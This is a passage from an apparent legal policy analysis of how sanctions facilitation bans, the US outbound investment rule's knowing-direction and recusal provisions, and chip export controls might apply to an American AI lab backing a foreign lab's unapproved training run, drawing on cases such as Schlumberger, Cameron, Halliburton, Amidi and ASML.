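- Cameron was a large, sophisticated firm that should have recognised the risk in such approvals.

Schlumberger bought Cameron in April 2016, a year after the guilty plea, and Cameron's managers approved three of the five contracts after the purchase. Schlumberger found the problem while bringing Cameron into its own compliance programme. Cameron then notified OFAC in June 2017, but OFAC did not count this as voluntary self-disclosure. OFAC did give Cameron credit for cooperating and for changing its procedures. The changes included an automatic block on Russian orders until someone had reviewed them, and a system in which staff who had to recuse themselves from Russian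 business acknowledged that duty.

The Cameron settlement is a weaker precedent for training runs than it first appears, because OFAC did not rely on a facilitation clause. The sanctions on Russian Arctic oil banned Americans from providing services to certain projects, and OFAC treated the managers' approval as a service. The Justice Department treated the technical help from Texas as a violation of the ban on trade with Iran and Sudan, which also covers services. The hypothetical duty on training runs forbids L to *conduct* a run but does not ban services to other people's runs. L's managers could therefore approve N's run, and L's engineers could repair it, unless Congress added either a facilitation clause or a ban on services.

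### Halliburton's unit in Dubai

Halliburton's Cayman Islands subsidiary was closer to what a careful lab would try to build than the arrangements in the Schlumberger and Cameron cases, where investigators could identify particular Americans who had taken part. Halliburton argued that no American had taken part.

Williams (2007), Halliburton's corporate secretary, set out that defence to a Senate subcommittee in *Halliburton Testimony*. The subsidiary dated from 1974 and had been in Dubai since 1978, so Halliburton had not created it to escape the 1995 sanctions. It had about 133 employees, including 40 Indians and 33 Iranians, and no director, manager or employee was a US citizen or permanent resident. Its managers and board decided which business to take. In 1995, three law firms had advised Halliburton and companies that later joined it that the sanctions did not apply to a foreign subsidiary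 if non-Americans made its decisions.

The main public case against Halliburton came from *Dick Cheney, Iran and Halliburton*, a partisan report by the Office of Senator Frank R. Lautenberg. Vice President Cheney had run Halliburton until 2000. According to the report, Halliburton's Cayman subsidiary shared an office suite, phone lines and fax lines in Dubai with KBR, a US subsidiary of Halliburton. The report also reproduced two Iranian requests for bids from 1997, each addressed by name to a man at the Cayman subsidiary. Halliburton would not tell the senator's office whether either man had worked for KBR.

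This is thin evidence of facilitation. Americans could have used the shared fax line to take part in a deal, but they may not have. The letters would have been more serious if the men had turned out to be KBR staff, because an employee of a US company would then have been handling Iranian business. Even then, the names on the envelopes wouldn't have shown who decided to bid.

Halliburton's own account also has a weak point in Williams's testimony that day-to-day decisions rested entirely with local management. Halliburton Energy Services, not the Cayman company, announced in January 2005 that it would take no new contracts in Iran, and the subsidiary took none after that. If someone higher in the group could end the unit's new business, the unit was not independent in every sense. Williams answered that ownership or control did not matter by itself under the rules, only whether the US parent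 actually took part or had to. On that view, a parent that could veto every deal was within the law if it never used that power or required anyone to ask for approval.

OFAC first asked Halliburton about the subsidiary in 2001 and took up the matter again in January 2004. It then referred the case to the Justice Department, and in July 2004 a federal prosecutor in Texas sent the company a grand jury subpoena for documents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Grand Jury Steps Up Inquiry Into Possible Halliburton Ties to Iran*, many US companies' subsidiaries were then working in Iran on the conditions that they were registered abroad, had no US employees and operated independently of their parent companies.

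The subsidiary kept working during the investigation. Its revenue from Iran was about $45 million in 2005, according to Halliburton's reply to questions from the US securities regulator (Carriere 2006, *Response letter to SEC re Iran and Syria 052506*). It finished its last Iranian contracts in 2007. Neither Carriere in the letter nor Williams in his testimony mentions the grand jury or says whether the company still faced possible charges. The case is therefore more useful as a guide to how each side would argue about independence than as a precedent.

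The 2012 ban covering controlled subsidiaries ended that argument for units like Halliburton's, but L could still make it about N, which L does not own. L could offer the same kind of evidence as Halliburton, including N's staff list, separate board and foreign registration. A prosecutor would ask who chose the model's design and who could cancel the training run.

### Approval records, emails and what they leave out

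Both Schlumberger and Cameron required foreign staff to ask US managers for permission, which produced much of the evidence. At Schlumberger, staff sent spending requests and technical queries through computer systems, and related emails showed what people knew. Cameron's case was simpler because the Roman staff's emails variously named the platform, described the equipment and gave the Russian Arctic as the destination. The managers could hardly claim to have misunderstood what they were approving.

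Budgets were also useful evidence because D&M's spending process tied a US person to every tool request from Iran over six years, whereas an email can show that a manager knew about one order. The process also let prosecutors link the Texas office to the oilfield work without relying on anyone's memory of a phone call.

L and N would leave fewer records of this kind because they are separate companies. N would have no reason to enter its orders in L's purchasing system or ask L's vice presidents for a signature. L's money would be harder to hide, since N could not easily explain receiving $280 million from an American lab without a contract. Direction would be easier to hide, because a senior researcher at L could settle the design of the run in one conversation with a friend at N.

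The known cases are also a poor guide to how often such arrangements break the law, because they over-represent companies that kept written approvals or that somebody had a reason to examine. Cameron's approvals came to light because a new owner reviewed its business, and according to the Office of Senator Frank R. Lautenberg, OFAC reopened the Halliburton matter after a television report. Settlements would not include firms that kept their Americans out of the work, and violations committed by telephone might never be noticed.

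An outsider could not easily have distinguished lawful work by Schlumberger's foreign staff from work that its managers in the US had facilitated. When Williams testified in April 2007, she complained that Schlumberger had said it would keep working in countries under US sanctions. As a foreign company, it could lawfully do so with foreign staff. But by then its managers in Texas had been approving equipment for Iran for three years, and the investigation did not begin until two years later.

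## When does a US person knowingly direct a foreign transaction?

The outbound rule's knowing-direction ban is section 850.303 of title 31, the Treasury Department's *Knowingly directing an otherwise prohibited transaction* (2024). A US person breaks it only if they have decision-making authority at a non-US person, use that authority to bring about a transaction, and know that the rule would prohibit a US person from making the same transaction. A ban like this would probably not have covered the Schlumberger engineers in Texas who helped colleagues in Iran and Sudan with faulty equipment. Prosecutors counted that help as part of the offence, although the engineers had decided nothing.

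### Authority and its use

A US person has the necessary authority if she can make, or "substantially participate in", decisions on behalf of a non-US person, alone or as part of a group. Suppose an American is one of nine directors of an investment fund in Singapore. She can't approve an investment by herself, but she has authority because she is part of the group that can. Several commenters on the draft wanted the group wording removed. The Treasury Department kept it, explaining in the preamble to the final rule that committees make many investment decisions, so the narrower wording would leave out a lot of corporate activity.

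The Treasury treats all officers and directors as having the authority to direct a transaction. Commenters pointed out that many of them have no say over investments and asked the Treasury to write that they "may" have this authority, but it declined. Anyone else has the authority only if she has "executive responsibilities", whatever her title. An American who runs a start-up's research division could therefore qualify even if the start-up calls her a consultant. A junior American researcher in the same division would not, even if her managers always took her advice.

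A US person with authority at a foreign company breaches the ban only by using that authority to "direct, order, decide upon, or approve" the transaction. The Treasury Department (2024) gave the example in its proposal of an American senior executive at a foreign company. She joins the leadership's discussions about buying shares in a quantum computing company with ties to a country of concern, then votes for the purchase, knowing that a US person could not lawfully make it. She has knowingly directed the purchase. She would not have directed it if she had withdrawn from every part of the decision, even if her colleagues had still bought the shares.

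The text doesn't settle whether a director who joins the discussions but votes against the purchase has directed it. She has not approved or ordered anything, but she belongs to a group that has "decided upon" the purchase, and she may have improved its terms. A cautious director would therefore stay out of the discussions.

A US company can also direct a foreign transaction. One commenter asked about a US entity that votes its shares or gives approvals without any American individual taking part. The Treasury answered that the ban applies to entities on the same terms as individuals. It also said that an investment fund's advisory committee generally has no authority if it can only comment on investments. If the committee must clear deals involving a conflict of interest, it has authority over those deals.

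By analogy, L might have authority at N if their contract required L's consent before N started a training run, but probably not if it only let L comment on the design. L could reply that the clause ties authority to officers, directors and people with executive responsibilities "at" the foreign company, and that a customer with a veto is none of these. A drafter who wanted to cover such vetoes would do better to name them in the text.

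### Routine business and decisions after the deal

The Treasury wrote the clause for investments, which companies make through identifiable decisions. In the preamble, it therefore treats an American who approves a foreign company's day-to-day business, such as its annual budget, staffing or procurement, as unlikely to be directing a prohibited transaction. It refused to make the same allowance for a company's expansion or move into a new line of business, since that can itself be a prohibited transaction.

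This distinction would work badly for training runs. An AI company prepares for a run by budgeting for it, hiring people and renting chips, so an American executive at N could do most of the preparation as routine business. A regulator that copied the clause would have to state that approving the budget or the chip contract for a particular run counts as approving the run.

The clause also does not cover what a US person does after the transaction. An American executive at the Singapore fund is allowed to help manage a prohibited investment that her colleagues made without her. An investment has a completion date, but a training run of L's size would last for weeks, and its operators might decide during that time to change the data, restart from an earlier point or extend the run. If "transaction" meant only the decision to start, an American could take charge of N's run on its second day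 without breaching the clause.

### Knowledge includes reason to know

In ordinary English, a person who "knowingly" directs a transaction is aware of what she is doing. The outbound rule has a wider definition in section 850.216, which the Treasury based on the one in US export controls. A US person has knowledge of a fact in any of three situations:

- She actually knows that it exists or is substantially certain to occur.
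- She is aware of a high probability that it exists or will occur.
- She has reason to know that it exists.

The "reason to know" standard can apply to someone who honestly did not know. Under section 850.104, a US person who fails to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" before a transaction may be treated as having had reason to know what the inquiry would have uncovered. The Treasury Department's proposed factors for judging an inquiry concerned the information a buyer should have been able to find and the contractual assurances it should have been able to get, according to the department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*.

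Suppose the Singapore fund is considering an investment in a Shanghai company that has trained a large language model. The rule prohibits a US person from making the investment if the training took more than 10^25 operations. The company's presentation mentions 20,000 accelerators running for three months, and the American director asks nothing about it. At the rate assumed for L's chips, that would be about 6×10^25 operations, so the Treasury could conclude that she had reason to know the training exceeded the threshold. Her position would be much better if she had asked how many operations the training took, got a written assurance that the number was below the threshold, and seen nothing to contradict it.

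The outbound standard is therefore stricter than one requiring actual knowledge, but more lenient than the facilitation ban's strict liability. A US person who makes an honest mistake has a defence if they took care, but may not have one if they were careless.

The Treasury used the words "actual knowledge" where it wanted to require it. A US investor who learns after a deal that the rule covered it must report the deal within 30 days, but only if the investor has "actual knowledge" of this. The Treasury confirmed that an investor who made a proper inquiry beforehand does not have to monitor the company afterwards.

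It is less clear whether the director must know the law as well as the facts. The definition of knowledge refers to facts and circumstances, which suggests that ignorance of the rule is no excuse. But section 850.303 requires her to know that the transaction "would be a prohibited transaction", which is a legal conclusion. A defendant could argue that she knew about the computation and the company's owners but had never heard of the outbound rule. The Treasury could reasonably answer that this reading would favour executives who never asked a lawyer.

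For the hypothetical duty on training runs, the relevant facts would be the size of the run and the lack of an approved safety case. An American on N's board would almost certainly know both if N planned 2×10^26 operations from the start. But the board might instead approve 9×10^25 operations, just under the threshold, with an option to continue if the results were good. She might then say that she had approved only a lawful run. The words "high probability" would help a regulator, who would have to prove only that she expected the extension, not that anyone had already decided on it.

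### Why the Treasury narrowed the clause

In an advance notice of August 2023, the Treasury first considered broader wording, which would have covered any US person who knowingly "orders, decides, approves, or otherwise causes to be performed" a transaction prohibited to US persons. The last phrase could have covered someone with no position at the foreign company. An American who made a loan that enabled a deal, or who persuaded the foreign buyer to go ahead, has arguably caused the deal.

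Commenters asked how involved a US person had to be for the ban to apply, at what stage of an investment, and through what kinds of company. They also wanted confirmation that the ban would not cover ordinary banking. In the 2024 proposal, the Treasury Department dropped "otherwise causes to be performed" and tied the ban to authority within the foreign entity. It said the new text was meant to be clear enough for Americans and their foreign employers to apply, to have little effect on junior and administrative staff, and to target the conduct that worried it without broadly affecting Americans' employment abroad.

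The final rule is narrower still. The proposal had treated senior advisers and anyone else with "senior-level authority" as having the relevant authority. A commenter objected that people who only advise can't normally order or approve anything, so the Treasury removed senior advisers and replaced "senior-level authority" with "executive responsibilities". The Treasury kept "substantially participate" because it was still worried about evasion.

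These choices suit the Treasury's aim, which was to stop US investors from giving companies tied to China both money and the benefits that come with it, such as managerial help, prestige, and access to talent and further investors. The typical loophole was for an American senior manager at a foreign fund to put the fund's money into such a company. If the manager stays out of the decision, the fund may still invest, but without American judgement behind the decision.

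A duty on large training runs would have a different purpose. An unsafe model is dangerous whether or not an American chose to train it, and keeping Americans out of N's boardroom would help only if N could not manage without them. The Treasury's reasons for narrowing the clause therefore apply only in part. The concern for clarity and for junior staff applies just as well to AI researchers, but excluding people who merely cause a transaction would exempt L's most important contribution, its money.

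### Lenders, advisers and suppliers

Commenters asked the Treasury to explicitly exempt banking, due diligence, administrative work and legal advice. It declined because it thought people who provide these services were unlikely to be substantially involved in an investment decision, and so did not need an exemption. In practice, a US bank, law firm or equipment supplier with no authority at the foreign company does not direct that company's transactions, no matter how useful its help is. This is the largest difference from the facilitation ban. In each row of the table, the foreign company's transaction fails the counterfactual test.

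| What the US person does | Facilitation, in the Iran wording | Knowing direction |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the transaction as a director of the foreign company | Yes, as approval | Yes, if she knew or had reason to know |
| Lends money specifically for the transaction, with no say in the company's decisions | Yes, as financing | No |
| Guarantees another lender's loan for it | Yes | No |
| Sends the company the business opportunity | Yes | No |
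| Repairs equipment for it as an outside engineer | Probably | No |
| Gives legal advice on how to carry it out | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Approves an annual budget from which the company later pays for it | Unclear | Unlikely |

Leaving lenders out of the outbound rule's direction clause matters less because the rule's main ban covers some of the money. Loans that convert into shares or give the lender certain rights can count as covered investments, as can money that passes through a foreign intermediary. In one of the Treasury's examples from 2024, an American invests in a foreign fund whose manager has a long record of buying into AI companies in a country of concern. A year later, the fund buys into one that US persons may not invest in. The American's original investment was prohibited because he had reason to know where the money was likely to go.

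The hypothetical duty has no equivalent, because it forbids L from conducting a run but not from paying for one. If Congress copied only section 850.303 and attached it to that duty, L could lend N the full $280 million as long as L took no part in N's decisions.

### The data-security rule's broader definition

The Justice Department has a similar clause in its data-security rule (28 CFR Part 202), which took effect in April 2025. The rule restricts deals that would give countries of concern, or people and companies tied to them, access to large sets of Americans' sensitive data. Section 202.305 bars US persons from knowingly directing a foreign company's data deals if they could not lawfully make those deals themselves. Under the rule, a person directs a deal by using any authority they have, alone or in a group, to make decisions for an entity. The person need not be an officer, director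 or executive, so a middle manager with authority over one kind of contract could meet the definition.

One of the Justice Department's examples resembles the offshore route for AI. Several Americans set up, own and run a foreign company that makes data deals that would be illegal for US persons. The department treats the Americans as having knowingly directed those deals. The example does not depend on which founder approved which deal, so running the company appears to be enough. The outbound clause would probably cover the same founders, since they would be directors or executives, but the Treasury would have to connect each of them to a decision about the particular investment.

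If L's American founders had set up N and ran it from San Francisco, a clause with this example attached would plainly cover them. It would not cover L just for paying, because in another of the examples, a US financial institution that finances a foreign company does not direct the company's forbidden data deals. The Justice Department also treats changing a foreign affiliate's policies to allow such deals as direction, while OFAC treats it as facilitation. A drafter could therefore add the rule on policy changes to a direction clause without banning every kind of help.

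### A US parent's duty to stop its subsidiary

When a US person controls the foreign company, the outbound rule imposes a further duty that does not depend on direction. Under section 850.302, a US parent must take "all reasonable steps" to stop its controlled foreign entity from making an investment that the rule forbids to US persons. The Treasury Department lists the measures it will look for:

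- agreements in which the subsidiary promises to comply
- the parent's use of its votes and other governance rights
- regular training and internal reporting
- written internal controls that the companies review periodically
- documented testing or audits of those controls

Commenters called this standard unachievable. One wanted the word "all" removed, and another wanted the Treasury to permit such transactions and require only a notice. The Treasury kept the duty because otherwise a US company could make its prohibited investments through a subsidiary. It also kept "all" because without it a parent might take some reasonable steps but skip the most important one.

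A US parent must try to prevent its subsidiary's prohibited deals, but it does not have to guarantee that none occur. In a note to section 850.302, the Treasury Department says it will consider all the relevant facts, including whether the parent's steps were reasonable. If a subsidiary's manager in Shanghai hid a deal from a parent with good controls, the parent should not be liable. The 2012 ban on subsidiaries' dealings with Iran is stricter, because it makes the US owner liable for the civil penalty whenever the subsidiary breaks it.

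Halliburton's defence was that it had left its Cayman subsidiary alone. Under section 850.302 of the outbound rule, a US parent that said this would be admitting a violation, because it has to use its power to stop the subsidiary's deal. An AI lab under a similar duty could not tell its London subsidiary to decide for itself whether to do an unapproved run. But L is not N's parent, so it would have no duty to stop N and, under the usual terms of a loan or research contract, little power to do so.

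### The first penalty under the programme

The Treasury's first penalty under the outbound rule involved a subsidiary of Amidi, LLC, the US parent of the Silicon Valley start-up investor Plug and Play Tech Center. On 19 April 2025 the subsidiary, a Chinese fund, invested $92,478 in Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology, a private AI and robotics developer also known as Noematrix. A US parent must notify the Treasury within 30 days when a foreign entity it controls makes a notifiable investment, and Amidi did not.

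Amidi's penalty was $200,000. The Treasury imposed it in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to the National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The legal maximum is the greater of $377,700 and twice the value of the transaction, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). Twice the investment would have been about $185,000, so the maximum was $377,700, and Amidi paid a little over half of that. The Treasury's announcement gives little detail about how it chose the amount, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Treasury Issues First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026).

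The penalty was for the missing notice, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the investment itself was illegal. The Treasury did not say which part of the rule required the notice, though a law firm's analysis, Legal 500's *Treasury's First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026), suggests it was the category for AI systems that control robots. According to Mondaq, the case is a sign that US parents will be penalised for their subsidiaries' violations even if the parents did not authorise or know about them. This is a fair warning about notices, but it overstates the risk for prohibited investments, where the parent's reasonable efforts would count in its favour.

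The Treasury did not accuse any American of ordering or approving the fund's investment, so the case sets no precedent on knowing direction. WilmerHale describes it as the programme's first publicly known enforcement action, so the Treasury had not publicly penalised anyone for knowing direction in the rule's first 21 months. Anyone interpreting "substantially participate" must therefore rely on the Treasury's explanations and a few examples.

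Amidi is more useful for showing what evidence each kind of case needs. The Treasury found the investment through its own market monitoring, not because Amidi reported itself. It could then build a case from the fund's ownership, the date of the investment and the missing filing, without knowing what anyone had discussed in a meeting. For a direction case, it would need evidence of who took part in the decision and what they knew, which an investor database is unlikely to contain.

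### The COINS Act and the proposed Part 851

The outbound rule originally rested on an executive order, which a later president could revoke. Congress removed that weakness with the COINS Act of 18 December 2025, which gave the Treasury 450 days to issue regulations, according to JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions*. The regulations are therefore due by 13 March 2027.

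The Treasury proposed those regulations on 22 October 2026 as a new Part 851 of title 31, and is taking comments until 7 December. Law firms disagree on whether Part 851 would replace the existing Part 850 or operate alongside it. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) explains that Part 850 would remain in title 31 but apply only to activities from the period it covers. Until a final rule takes effect, section 850.303 still governs knowing direction.

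The main proposed change to the direction rule is to the transactions it covers. Section 850.303 now applies only to prohibited transactions, so an American director of the Singapore fund may vote for an investment that would merely be notifiable if she made it herself, and she has no duty to report it. According to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026), the proposal would extend "knowingly directing" to notifiable transactions. The National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) lists directing certain foreign persons' transactions as a type of covered transaction, alongside share purchases and joint ventures. The director would then presumably have to notify the Treasury of the fund's deal.

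This would give the Treasury a record of Americans who make decisions at foreign investors, which it now lacks. A similar rule for training runs could require any US person who helped decide on a large foreign run to report it, even if the run was lawful. If L's researchers did not report their part in N's run, the regulator could penalise them for the missing report, as it did Amidi, without having to prove that the run was illegal.

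Other parts of the proposal would affect how easily the Treasury could prove knowledge. The National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the Treasury would judge an investor's inquiry partly by whether the investor had taken account of information the Treasury had supplied. Anyone could confidentially submit information about foreign companies that might be covered, and investors could ask for non-binding feedback on a planned deal. An American director whom the Treasury had warned about a company would find it hard to claim later that she had no reason to know. The proposal also exempts investments up to $50,000 from notification, but this would not have helped Amidi.

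The proposal would also replace the current computing thresholds and intended-use tests for AI with a ban on covered investments in developing any "super intelligence", a term that Dechert reads as extending beyond frontier models. China, with Hong Kong and Macau, is now the only country of concern, and the proposal would add Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Maduro-era Venezuela. Canada is not on the list, and the main ban would still be on investing, not training. An American who sat on N's board and voted for its training run would therefore break neither the current rule nor the proposed one.

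## What happens when Americans step aside and foreign staff carry on?

Recusal means that a US person withdraws from every part of a decision and leaves it to foreign colleagues. Under the outbound rule, it protects an American executive at a foreign company even if the company then makes an investment she could not lawfully make herself. Sanctions law can also allow recusal, but when and why a company adopts it can matter.

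Recusal prevents the forbidden work only if the foreign colleagues can't do it without the Americans. The best evidence comes from the semiconductor industry, where an October 2022 US rule made many Americans stop working with Chinese chipmakers within days.

### What a director must stay out of

To rely on recusal under section 850.303(b), as the U.S. Department of the Treasury wrote it, a US person has to withdraw from all of these activities:

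- formal approval and decision-making on the transaction, including making a recommendation
- reviewing, editing, commenting on, approving and signing the transaction documents
- negotiating with the investment target or another counterparty, such as a joint-venture partner

An American director of the Singapore fund who skips the vote but corrects a draft of the share purchase agreement has not recused herself, so she loses the automatic protection. To prove she broke the rule, the Treasury would still have to show that she used her authority to direct, order, decide upon or approve the purchase.

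The clause makes no exception for a recommendation *against* a transaction. Suppose N had one American on its board, and she thought the training run was unsafe. Under a copy of this clause, she would lose the protection of recusal if she said so in the board's discussions. If she left the room instead, the discussion would lose the director most likely to object. A drafter who cared about safety would let a US person argue against a run, or ask for more tests, and still count as recused.

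The list also omits setting the fund's general strategy, choosing the people who will decide, and sharing in the profits. An American founder could hire three foreign partners because she knows which AI companies they like, then stay away from the meeting where they buy one. Her choice of partners probably affected the result more than her vote would have, but she may still have recused herself as the clause defines it.

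The colleagues who stay in the meeting have to be non-US persons at that moment, so a Singaporean partner who dials in from a hotel in New York would have to leave the call too.

Recusal by individuals also does not relieve a US parent of its duty to take all reasonable steps to stop a prohibited deal by a foreign entity it controls. The outbound rule treats a fund's investment adviser as its parent, so a US firm that advises the Singapore fund must try to stop the deal even if it owns no part of the fund and every American there has stepped aside. Recusal therefore frees a foreign company to go ahead only if no US person controls it, as is true of N.

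### Recusal in the proposed Part 851

The Treasury's October 2026 proposal appears to keep the same approach. Dechert warns that abstaining from the final vote is not enough for recusal under proposed section 851.209(a)(6), because the clause also addresses recommendations, work on transaction documents and negotiations.

According to Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026), extending knowing direction to notifiable transactions would give individual Americans who work for foreign investors new notification duties. The larger change is that a director who recused herself would presumably avoid these duties, since she would not have directed the transaction.

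Many directors may prefer missing one discussion to filing a detailed report on their employer's deal. The Treasury Department received only about 100 notifications of any kind in the programme's first 21 months. The new duty would add notifications from some Americans at foreign investors, but probably not from those who stepped aside.

### Recusal under sanctions law

Section 560.208, the facilitation ban for Iran, has no list of activities to avoid. Recusal works there only because a US person who does nothing for a transaction has not approved, financed, facilitated or guaranteed it. Latham & Watkins' *US Treasury Dept Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* compared the Treasury's 2024 draft of the direction clause to the facilitation bans in most sanctions programmes. Both use a counterfactual test, but stepping aside is much harder under sanctions.

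An American director can satisfy the outbound rule by leaving a decision to others. A facilitation ban also bars American staff from helping to carry it out, whether by repairing a pump, moving money or forwarding an order. Schlumberger's recusal policy did not prevent all such help.

The timing of the policy also matters. If a French company has always let its non-American managers decide on Russian business alone, its American finance director can stay out when a Russian order arrives. But if the company adopts that policy only so that the order can proceed without her, an American who helps to change the policy may be facilitating the order, much as section 560.417 provides for Iran.

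Section 850.303(b) of the outbound rule sets no conditions on timing or motive, so the Singapore director can decide on the morning of the meeting to stay away. But if the fund's own rules require her signature, someone has to change them first, and she would be wise to leave that to her colleagues.

In 2012 the United States banned American-controlled foreign subsidiaries from dealing with Iran, so a recusal policy for Iranian business is now useful mainly to Americans at independent foreign companies.

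### Does recusal confine liability or only change the staff?

Defenders of recusal can say that it puts liability on the people who decide. A foreign company's investment may be lawful for its foreign directors, and it would be harsh to punish an American colleague who had no part in it. Without recusal, Americans abroad would risk liability for decisions they could not control, and foreign firms would have a reason not to hire them. The Treasury wanted to avoid that when it narrowed the direction clause. Recusal also gives the American a definite step to take, which the minutes can record.

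The objection is that the work Americans are forbidden to do goes ahead without them. If two of the Singapore fund's five partners are American and step aside, the other three can buy the same shares at the same price that afternoon. A company that knows the rule can also give the important jobs to foreigners in advance.

The disagreement depends partly on what the law is for. Recusal serves the outbound rule's aim of withholding American expertise and contacts, even if the foreign fund still invests. But the hypothetical duty on training runs would fail if N finished its run without L's researchers, even if they had recused themselves fully.

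### The ban on "support" for Chinese chipmaking

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, announced new controls on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. They also limited what US persons could do for Chinese chip plants. Those limits took effect on 12 October, nine days before most of the other controls, according to Winston & Strawn's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries*.

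Section 744.6 of title 15 bans US persons from "supporting" certain activities without a licence. Unlike the facilitation and direction clauses, it can apply even if Americans are allowed to do the foreign person's part themselves. It mainly concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and military intelligence. In 2022, BIS informed US persons that some work for advanced Chinese chip plants could also amount to support.

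*Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, the regulation's text on the government's eCFR website, defines support very broadly. Support includes shipping foreign-made goods that the US person knows will be used for a listed purpose, and facilitating such shipments. It also includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" that purpose. Financing, servicing and negotiating are among the examples given. The Commerce Department's 2025 statement on AI training draws on the same section.

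The word "employment" covers much more than the outbound rule's direction clause. If Congress applied this definition to unapproved training runs, an American who took a junior research job at N would be supporting the run as long as she knew that her work *may* help it, even if she made no decisions about it.

The current rule on chips is narrower than the general definition. BIS refined the US-person restrictions in October 2023, as Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023) reported. As of August 2026, the rule applies to a US person who authorises or carries out the delivery of certain foreign-made items, or services them. It excludes clerical work and "otherwise implementing a decision to approve" a delivery. So a sales director who approves shipping an etching machine to an advanced plant in Shanghai needs a licence, but the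 clerk who books the lorry does not.

The rule also does not apply to individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in a listed group of partner countries, unless a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country owns most of the company. This exemption makes little difference at a US company, which is itself a US person and still needs the licence. At a Dutch or Japanese company, however, an American engineer can now service a machine in China without breaking this part of US law.

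Whether an engineer needs a licence depends on whom they are working for at the time. In the regulation's example, a freelancer may do the work for a company from a partner country but needs a licence to do the same work for a company from elsewhere.

If a rule on training runs copied this exclusion, Americans could work on N's run, because Canada is one of the partner countries. The exclusion is sensible if the partner country restricts the same activity itself, but N can do the run only because Canada does not restrict it.

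### ASML and the American toolmakers

BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported on 19 October that the American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had withdrawn employees from China's top memory chipmaker. The withdrawals are weak evidence about recusal, because the companies themselves were US persons. If Lam had replaced an American engineer with a Malaysian one, Lam would still have been servicing the machine.

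ASML is a better test because it is Dutch. It makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips, and has staff in several countries. Its US managers emailed employees in the United States, telling them to refrain "either directly, or indirectly" from servicing, shipping to or supporting any customer in China until further notice. According to EMSNow's *ASML Tells Employees to Stop Servicing Chinese Customers; TSMC Gets One-Year Waiver*, the instruction covered US citizens, green-card holders and foreign nationals living in the country. ASML confirmed to Koc (2022), a Bloomberg reporter, that the email was genuine and called the instruction a precaution while it assessed the rules.

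The email went further than the law because it covered every customer in China, while the rule covered only some plants. But the US managers sent it only to staff in the United States, even though an American at ASML's Dutch headquarters was also a US person.

Under the US-person rule, ASML's non-American engineers in Europe and Asia could keep serving Chinese customers. The company said it could still ship its less advanced machines from Europe, and it estimated the total indirect effect of the US measures at about 5 percent of its order backlog. This suggests ASML did not need its American staff to keep most of its Chinese business. It doesn't show how many repairs foreign engineers took over, or how long machines stood idle in the meantime.

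Those delays could have been expensive. eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel* noted that chip plants run their equipment 24 hours a day and predicted that losing lithography support engineers would significantly reduce productivity. It made that forecast in the first days, when ASML was still working out which plants the rule covered.

The Netherlands published its own controls on advanced chipmaking equipment in June 2023, and they took effect that September. Dutch restrictions bind ASML itself, so the company could not avoid them by sending a Dutch engineer instead of an American, as it could with the US-person rule. In July, BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that the new US and Dutch controls might reduce Chinese firms' existing capacity over time, because China had few domestic alternatives for repairing or replacing foreign machines.

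### US citizens at Chinese chip companies

The 2022 rule threatened the jobs of Americans employed by Chinese companies. The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 US citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese semiconductor companies, according to Geek News Central's *American Executives Working in China Affected by U.S. Chip Restrictions* (2022). Many were chief executives, vice presidents or chairmen. Gordon (2022) wrote in Fortune that the rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives and force some to choose between their citizenship and their job.

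At first, it was unclear which jobs were illegal. Cao reported in the South China Morning Post that the new restrictions did not mention employment but could cover it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warned in *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* that Americans would find it very difficult, if not impossible, to do engineering research or technical support for Chinese chip firms. The current text is less sweeping. An American who designs a machine but does not deliver it, service it or authorise its delivery may be outside the chip rule.

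The best-documented company is Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Shanghai toolmaker whose founder and chairman, Gerald Yin Zhiyao, was a US citizen.

| Person, a US citizen at the start | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei | Left AMEC's list of core technical personnel | Still employees |
| Du Zhiyou | Left the board | Still deputy general manager and a core technical employee |
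| Huang Qing | Left the board | Nothing; he no longer held any post at AMEC |
| Gerald Yin | Became a Chinese national | Still chairman |

Shen reports in *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside* that the changes involving Ni and Yang cut AMEC's core technical list from nine people to seven. AMEC cited "personal reasons" for both changes. According to the South China Morning Post, Du and Huang gave the same explanation for leaving the board, and Fan Xiaoning, a Chinese citizen, resigned as a director with them. The US-person rule can't have been Fan's reason, so it may not have been the only reason for the others.

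Yin's change of nationality is easier to establish than his motive. AMEC's annual report for 2022 listed him as an American and its report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese national, according to Yicai Global's *Yin Zhiyao, the founder of China Micro Semiconductor, renounced his American citizenship* (2025). The news drew wide attention when AMEC released the later report in April 2025, according to zhangxinyue's *China Semiconductor CEO Renounces U.S. Citizenship Amid Intensifying Tech Tensions with Washington* (2025). The 2022 listing means that he remained an American for at least some weeks after the rule took effect. AMEC might have let non-American colleagues authorise the deliveries that the rule covered, which would have been a form of recusal, or it might have had another basis for thinking his work lawful.

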